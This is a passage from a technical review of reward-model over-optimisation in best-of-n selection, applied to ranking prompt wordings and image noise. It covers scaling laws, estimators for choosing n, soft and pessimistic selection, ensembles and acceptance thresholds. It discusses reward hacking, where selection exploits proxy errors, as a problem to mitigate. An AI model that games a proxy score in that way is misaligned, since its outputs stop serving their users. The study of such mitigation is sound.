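The M labelled comparisons cover at most 2M different responses. They give no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the labelled responses suit the prompt. Even if we knew their exact rewards, choosing the best one would gain at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) over the average, since the rewards are normally distributed.

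Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to this limit. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which ranks them all. Choosing the best response that suits the prompt then gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large. The law keeps the same form when the labels are noisy, though its constant changes.

The label limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With p = 1, the limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Doubling the 3.8σ limit would take about a trillion comparisons.

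To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score for any N up to 8,192. In a second test, they reweighted the sampled responses by their proxy scores instead of picking the top one. This imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty without training the generator.

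They then fitted the peak gain as a + b × f(M) for four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for four of their ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
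| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence on whether √log M fits better than log M. For the 0.6B proxy the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the 1.7B and 4B proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better. The two functions are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M never differs from a straight line in log M by more than about 4% of its total rise.

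The experiment does not test all of the theory. Each gain is taken at the best N, so the fits test how the gain depends on M but not on K. The law sets an upper limit and does not describe how far the reward falls beyond the peak. In the proof, labels give no information about unlabelled responses, but a real reward model generalises to them. All 128 test prompts were new, so the gains came entirely from such generalisation. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the formula than for the explanation behind it.

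### What carries over to ranking inputs

Some of these results apply to inputs without new experiments. The formula for V(n), the condition for a single turning point and the gain at n = 2 require only independent candidates and a fixed scoring rule, so they hold whether the candidates are prompts, noise samples or finished answers.

The fitted constants do not carry over to input classifiers. Gao and colleagues' proxies score the finished answer, while an input classifier must predict what the generator will do, so its errors may have a different pattern. The parabola also cannot hold indefinitely for a success rate, because it falls without limit and a success rate cannot go below zero. An input ranker's curve should level off at the success rate of its top-scoring candidates, though neither Prompt-OIRL nor the image-noise study tested this inference.

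It is also untested whether the gain from ranking inputs grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues counted comparisons between responses to the same prompt, while a success classifier usually learns from single runs marked 1 or 0. Many of those labels mainly show which items are hard, so the classifier may need more of them to rank the wordings of one item equally well. Aouad and colleagues also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest 1,000. For input rankers, their result is at most weak evidence about the value of more items, and no evidence about the value of running each wording more often.

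When a fixed classifier's errors are rare, best-of-n with a modest n can do only limited damage. The density n uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so selection can make any group of candidates at most n times as common. If the classifier badly overrates one wording in 1,000, best-of-16 picks such a wording at most 1.6% of the time, and best-of-100 at most 10%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a similar bound for checkers that accept or reject finished answers. The loss from wrongly accepted answers is at most N times the rate at which the checker accepts wrong ones, so with few samples the checker works almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer. But a modest n offers little protection when errors are common among the top scores. In the example that peaks at n = 8, the true reward starts to fall at the 89th percentile, so the decline affects 11% of all candidates.

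Repeated search can apply much more selection pressure than a single round of best-of-n with the same number of scorings. Suppose a program picks the best of 16 wordings, writes 16 variations of the winner, picks the best of those, and continues for ten rounds. It scores only 160 wordings, but the divergences from each round can add up to as much as 18 nats relative to ten rounds of random choices. A single round would need about 250 million candidates to reach that figure. The closest evidence is the inflated scores in Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, but the effect may be larger or smaller for a classifier.

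Training a prompt writer to maximise the classifier's score removes the limit that n places on selection, because the writer can learn to always use a kind of wording that the classifier overrates. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning results suggest that the true success rate would eventually fall, but they trained an answer generator against a reward model, not a prompt writer against an input classifier. The same concern applies to image noise if a program repeatedly adjusts one draw to raise its predicted score instead of choosing among fresh draws.

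## Ways to limit over-optimisation

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to stop adding candidates at the n where the true reward peaks. Other methods select less aggressively, combine several classifiers, or reject every candidate when none looks good enough. Researchers have tested these methods only on finished outputs or simulated scores. Most of the arithmetic also applies to inputs, but the benefits could be larger or smaller.

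### Choosing n from graded candidates

To find the best n, a developer needs items left out of the classifier's training, with several scored and graded candidates for each. One could repeatedly draw n candidates, keep the top-scoring one and record its grade, but this takes new candidates for every n. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, instead averages over every possible set of n out of N graded candidates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same *subset-average estimator*. If gᵢ is the grade of the candidate in position i, counting from the lowest score, then

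estimated true reward at n = sum of gᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

This is the calculation suggested earlier for the scored pictures in the image study. Here are the weights for five wordings of one question.

| Position by score | Success rate | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
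| 4 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Estimated success rate | | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The classifier scores the last wording too high, so the estimate peaks at n = 2 and falls to 0.40 at n = 5. In practice, the developer averages these curves over many questions. This also averages out the random variation between runs, so one run per wording is enough. With 200 questions and 20 wordings each, 4,000 generations give the whole curve up to n = 20.

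The grades should come from a source that selection cannot over-optimise. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, as the grader. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but according to the paper, they would probably be too high for large enough n, because selection would eventually over-optimise the second model too. An answer key or a good set of unit tests largely avoids this problem.

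*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives weights that need only one graded candidate per item. This suits input ranking, where scoring is much cheaper than generating. The developer generates from one randomly drawn wording and scores M others. If b of those score lower and none tie, the graded outcome gets the weight

n × C(b, n − 1) / C(M, n − 1)

For n = 4 and M = 15, a wording that outscores 12 of the 15 others gets a weight of 1.93, and one that outscores all of them gets 4. Averaging weight times outcome over many questions estimates the success rate of best-of-4, so old records can be reused if their wordings were random. The estimate is noisy for large n because most weights are close to zero. For n = 16, a thousand such questions give an estimate about as precise, at best, as 120 direct tests.

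A different problem arises if the developer picks wordings by their measured success rates, because the runs used to pick the winner tend to overstate its performance. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) address this by splitting the measurements. With three runs per wording, for example, their method selects a winner on the first two runs, grades it on the third, and repeats with each of the other runs held out. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance when selection uses two runs. They prove that when selection uses all three runs, those runs cannot also give an estimate that is unbiased for every possible distribution of scores, but one fresh run of the winner can. Their experiments use only simulated scores.

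Setting n at the highest point of a noisy curve brings back the winner's curse, so n should be chosen on one half of the items and tested on the other. Gui and colleagues did this using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In one half, they compared the average true reward of the four top-scoring answers with that of all answers. If the top four were worse, they chose a cap on n and tested it on the other half. They covered 65 combinations of task and trained reward model. Failures among the top scores were rare and all occurred in code generation. The check predicted where a cap would help, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did.

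The best n also depends on the scorer's inputs. In another of their tests, a reward model called Tulu ranked 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. The success rate peaked at n = 64 when the model was given both the question and the answer. It peaked at n = 4 when the model was given only the answer, and then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256. A developer who changes the classifier's inputs should therefore measure the curve again.

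The curve does not cover values of n larger than the number of graded candidates per item. Suppose a defect affects only the top 1% of wordings by score. Under a bound proved by Gui and colleagues, it can change the success rate by at most 18 percentage points for best-of-20, but by up to 63 for best-of-100. Twenty graded wordings per question could easily miss the defect.

### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that searches for the peak directly. It needs pairs of proxy and true rewards. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u and looks for the n where the slope of the true reward is zero:

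∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In the earlier example with Q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰, the slope is 1/(n + 1)² − 10/(n + 20)². It is zero at n = 7.8, which HedgeTune rounds to 8. The method relies on the curve turning only once, because otherwise the solution could be a minor peak or a low point. For plain best-of-n, it is safer to compute the subset average for every n and choose the n with the highest average. HedgeTune is more useful for settings that can take any value, such as the strength of soft best-of-n.

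Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score for most responses, but made it fall as the score rose among the very highest ones. HedgeTune found the peak of the resulting curve. Because they had the true reward of every response, the test shows that the algorithm works, but not how few graded candidates it needs.

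In their tests with trained proxies, stopping at the peak avoided the decline described earlier. Where the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, using no selection worked best.

Aouad and colleagues suggest a rule that needs no graded candidates. With M training comparisons, of which a share p is relevant to a given prompt, the KL divergence should be about ln(pM). For 1,000 comparisons, n is about 2,700 if p is 1 and about 26 if p is 0.01. Nobody knows p for a real classifier, so the rule is too imprecise to replace a measured curve.

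### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, the randomised method described earlier, picks candidate i of the n it draws with probability

e^(λsᵢ) / (e^(λs₁) + … + e^(λsₙ))

where sᵢ is its score and λ (written β in the earlier divergence bound) sets the strength of selection. Here are the probabilities for three wordings of the egg question.

| Wording | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
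| Facts first | 0.78 | 33% | 38% | 57% | 95% |
| Step by step | 0.75 | 33% | 36% | 42% | 5% |
| Question first | 0.41 | 33% | 26% | 1% | 0% |

The choice is completely random at λ = 0 and close to ordinary best-of-n at λ = 100. With a fixed λ, drawing more candidates strengthens selection only up to a limit. At λ = 10, a wording that scores 0.99 is only e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.90, however many candidates there are. This protects against the overrated wordings in the earlier example, which best-of-500 almost always picked. If the scores are accurate, however, the randomness loses some of the possible gain.

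Aminian and colleagues analyse this trade-off through *regret*, the gap between the true reward of the best possible choice and that of the selected candidate. They scale both rewards from 0 to 1 by rank and prove that

regret ≤ √ε × (√C₁ + √C₂) + 2√(½ ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n)) + ln(C₂)/λ

C₁ is 1 divided by the probability that a random candidate has the highest possible proxy reward, and C₂ is the same for the true reward. The proxy's error, ε, also depends on λ, rising from the mean squared error when λ is close to zero to the largest squared error on any candidate as λ grows. The first term therefore comes from relying on the proxy, the second from drawing too few candidates, and the third from selecting too weakly.

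The formula explains why a moderate λ can give a smaller upper bound on regret than ordinary best-of-n when the proxy has a few large errors. But a smaller bound does not prove that the actual regret is smaller, and the bound can be too loose to be useful. If C₁ and C₂ are both 100 and the proxy's typical error is 0.05, the first term alone is at least 1, the largest possible regret.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on answers from the 1-billion-parameter model Olmo-2 to prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, with a language model judging harmlessness. With a weak proxy, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. Using a stronger proxy helped far more than softening the selection. It raised the harmlessness score from about 0.5 to above 0.8, while the weak proxy's results all lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

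Soft best-of-n had a larger effect in Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic test. When the top 5% of scores were misleading, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They tuned λ using the true reward, so a developer would still need graded candidates to tune it.

They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which runs best-of-n with a random n, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. The only setting to tune is the average n. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward.

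### Ensembles

An *ensemble* uses several trained classifiers and ranks candidates by their average or lowest score. Suppose three classifiers give one wording 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and another 0.72, 0.74 and 0.70. The first has the higher average (0.75 against 0.72), but the second has the higher minimum (0.70 against 0.40). Ranking by the minimum penalises disagreement, which often indicates that a candidate is unlike the training data. However, it also means that one bad classifier can give a good candidate a low rank.

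Averaging reduces errors that differ between classifiers. If each classifier's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation c, the average of k classifiers has an error variance of

v × (c + (1 − c)/k)

In the winner's curse example, true success probabilities have a variance of 0.01 and the errors have a variance of 0.03. With these variances, best-of-16 gives the following gain.

| Correlation between errors | 1 classifier | 5 classifiers | 100 classifiers |
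|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.140 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

Adding more classifiers doesn't remove the errors they all share. For example, classifiers trained on the same data are all likely to overrate the padded prompts described earlier, so both the average and the minimum of their scores would be too high. A text-embedding classifier and a linear probe would probably share fewer errors than five copies of one design, but both could still learn the same false cue from the same training data.

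In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported that ensembles help when small reward models are trained to imitate a gold model, a setting much like that of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Eisenstein and colleagues were more cautious that year, concluding in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". More recently, Gui and colleagues described ensembles as a remedy for only some kinds of over-optimisation. For an input ranker, extra classifiers would take little compute compared with generation, so an ensemble is worth trying even if it only removes the errors that its members do not share.

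### Pessimistic selection

A classifier can have a small average error and still badly overrate the candidates that selection favours. Let w be how many times as likely selection makes a candidate, compared with random choice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error among selected candidates ≤ √(mean squared error × average of w²)

where both averages on the right are over random candidates. For best-of-n, w is n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1). If a classifier's typical error is 0.05, the selected candidates' scores could be too high by up to 0.14 on average with n = 16, and by up to 0.35 with n = 100.

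*Pessimistic selection* limits this possible damage by penalising large values of w. Huang and colleagues introduced such a method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). As *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* describes it, the method maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which is the average of w² minus 1. If the penalty is β/2 times this divergence, setting the derivative to zero gives

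w = (s − τ)/β for scores above τ, and 0 otherwise

The cutoff τ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.2 and four equally likely wordings that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the cutoff is 0.43. The method picks the first three wordings 58%, 33% and 8% of the time and never picks the fourth. Its weights rise linearly with the score, while soft best-of-n weights rise exponentially.

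Huang and colleagues prove that their method achieves the best possible average true reward when the proxy's mean squared error is small and the sampled distribution is close enough to a good one. Ordinary best-of-n does not achieve this, and it gets worse when n is too large. Their method avoids this decline, but it has to estimate quantities such as the cutoff and accept or reject candidates at random. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality*, tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results than their method in practice or needed fewer samples.

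Tuned best-of-n is also optimal in theory when every candidate is either right or wrong. This result applies to finished answers but not to prompt wordings, whose true rewards are probabilities between 0 and 1.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality* proposes a simpler rule, which is to draw N candidates and return a random one from the top N/M. M sets the strength of selection, and a larger N only makes the cutoff more precise. In the example where ordinary best-of-n peaks at 0.75 with n = 8, picking at random from the top fifth gives about 0.78, even with 1,000 candidates. This works because the top fifth includes many good candidates ranked just below the overrated ones.

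The paper proves that the response this rule selects beats a random one about as often as the response selected by best-of-n with the best n, and that this guarantee does not get worse as N grows. But the developer still has to choose M, and in the same example, picking from the top 1% gives only 0.54.

### Acceptance thresholds

None of the methods so far helps when every candidate is poor. With an *acceptance threshold*, the system can send the original prompt or refer the question to a person when no candidate scores high enough. This requires calibrated scores and a threshold that rises with the number of candidates, n.

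Suppose every wording of a hard question succeeds only 10% of the time, but the classifier wrongly gives 5% of wordings a score above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts a wording 5% of the time with one candidate, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32.

Rho and Lee measured this effect using a 270-million-parameter model that continued the openings of negative film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and counted a continuation as acceptable if it was more positive than negative. Between N = 1 and N = 32, the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model accepted rose from 104 to 210, even though the average true reward also rose.

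To keep this risk constant, Rho and Lee collect the scores of responses to hard prompts. Let F(r) be the share of these scores that are at most r. Since a reward of 0 separates acceptable from unacceptable responses in their model, they choose the threshold τ for N candidates so that

F(τ)ᴺ = F(0)

If 95% of the hard-prompt scores are below zero, the threshold for 16 candidates is the 99.7th percentile of those scores. In one experiment, the thresholds for 4, 16 and 32 candidates correspond to acceptance probabilities of 0.56, 0.65 and 0.68.

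Their method, *best of mini-N in-loop*, also generates in batches. It draws, say, 16 candidates and stops if the best passes the threshold for 16. Otherwise it draws another 16 and compares the best so far with the threshold for 32. If that candidate also falls short, the method can return it anyway or give no answer.

| Measure | Best-of-32 | Up to two batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses accepted | 210 | 63 |
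| Share of accepted responses that were acceptable | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Average true reward | 0.486 | 0.466 |

The batch method accepted fewer failures, but its stricter threshold also rejected many good responses, which the average reward does not show. Judging by the first two rows, best-of-32 accepted about 1,540 good responses and the batch method only about 1,040. These totals exceed the 1,000 test prompts that Rho and Lee report, so the counts probably include more than one response per prompt. The experiment used a single small task with simulated human choices.

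With a fixed threshold of zero, the batch method instead saves time, and average speed improved by more than 22%. An input ranker would save less, because scoring another batch of wordings usually takes far less time than generating an answer, so raising the threshold is more useful for inputs.

### Retraining on selected candidates

If a classifier is trained on random candidates, its training data contains few of the candidates that selection later favours. The developer can add more by running the ranker, generating from its top choices and grading the results. If one wording in 1,000 is badly overrated, 1,000 random wordings contain about one such case, while the top choices from 1,000 sets of 16 can contain up to about 16. In a running system, the generator has already produced these outputs, so the only extra work is grading and retraining.

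The new data help only if the classifier can fit the pattern in them. In the earlier example, a straight line fitted to wordings that ask for one to four steps of reasoning badly overrated a wording that asks for ten. Adding the ten-step wording to the training data changes the line to 0.604 − 0.016k, where k is the number of steps. The ranker no longer picks ten steps, but it now picks one step, which succeeds only 49% of the time and is the worst of the original four wordings. A model that also includes k² would fit all five points and correctly rank four steps highest among them.

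The training data should also keep some random candidates. If all new rows came from winning candidates, the classifier would learn little about how they differ from the wordings it rejected. Retraining can make the classifier overrate a new kind of candidate, so the developer should measure the curve for n again after each retraining. Prompt-OIRL and the image-noise study did not test retraining on selected inputs.

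### Generating from the top few and checking the outputs

A ranker can also pass several candidates to the generator and use a second model or a set of tests to choose among the outputs. This catches failures that no input classifier could predict. In the example of the 16 egg wordings, the best four succeed 80% of the time. The success rates below assume a perfect classifier, a perfect checker and independent runs.

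| Outputs generated | From the top-ranked wordings | From random wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 97.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second output. As the number of outputs grows, ranking the inputs adds less, because with a perfect checker, one right answer is enough. With four outputs, ranking beats random wordings by just two points.

A real checker makes mistakes, so it raises the success rate by less than a perfect one would. If two outputs come from wordings that each succeed 80% of the time, and the checker picks the right output in 75% of the pairs where only one is right, the success rate rises from 80% to 88%, by the earlier formula for n = 2. The checker is a second proxy reward, so selection can over-optimise it too, although choosing among only two or four outputs limits the damage. The top few inputs may also share the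 weakness that made the classifier overrate them. If all four are padded versions of the same prompt, generating from each of them offers little protection, so it is better to choose high-scoring wordings that differ from each other.

Generating four outputs takes about four times as much compute as generating one, plus the compute for checking them. At roughly $0.0004 per answer, the GPT-3.5 price in the Prompt-OIRL study, the three extra answers cost about $0.0012 per question. For SDXL on an A100, three extra pictures take about 19 seconds. To test whether the input classifier still adds anything, a fair comparison would use randomly chosen inputs with the same number of generations and the same checker.
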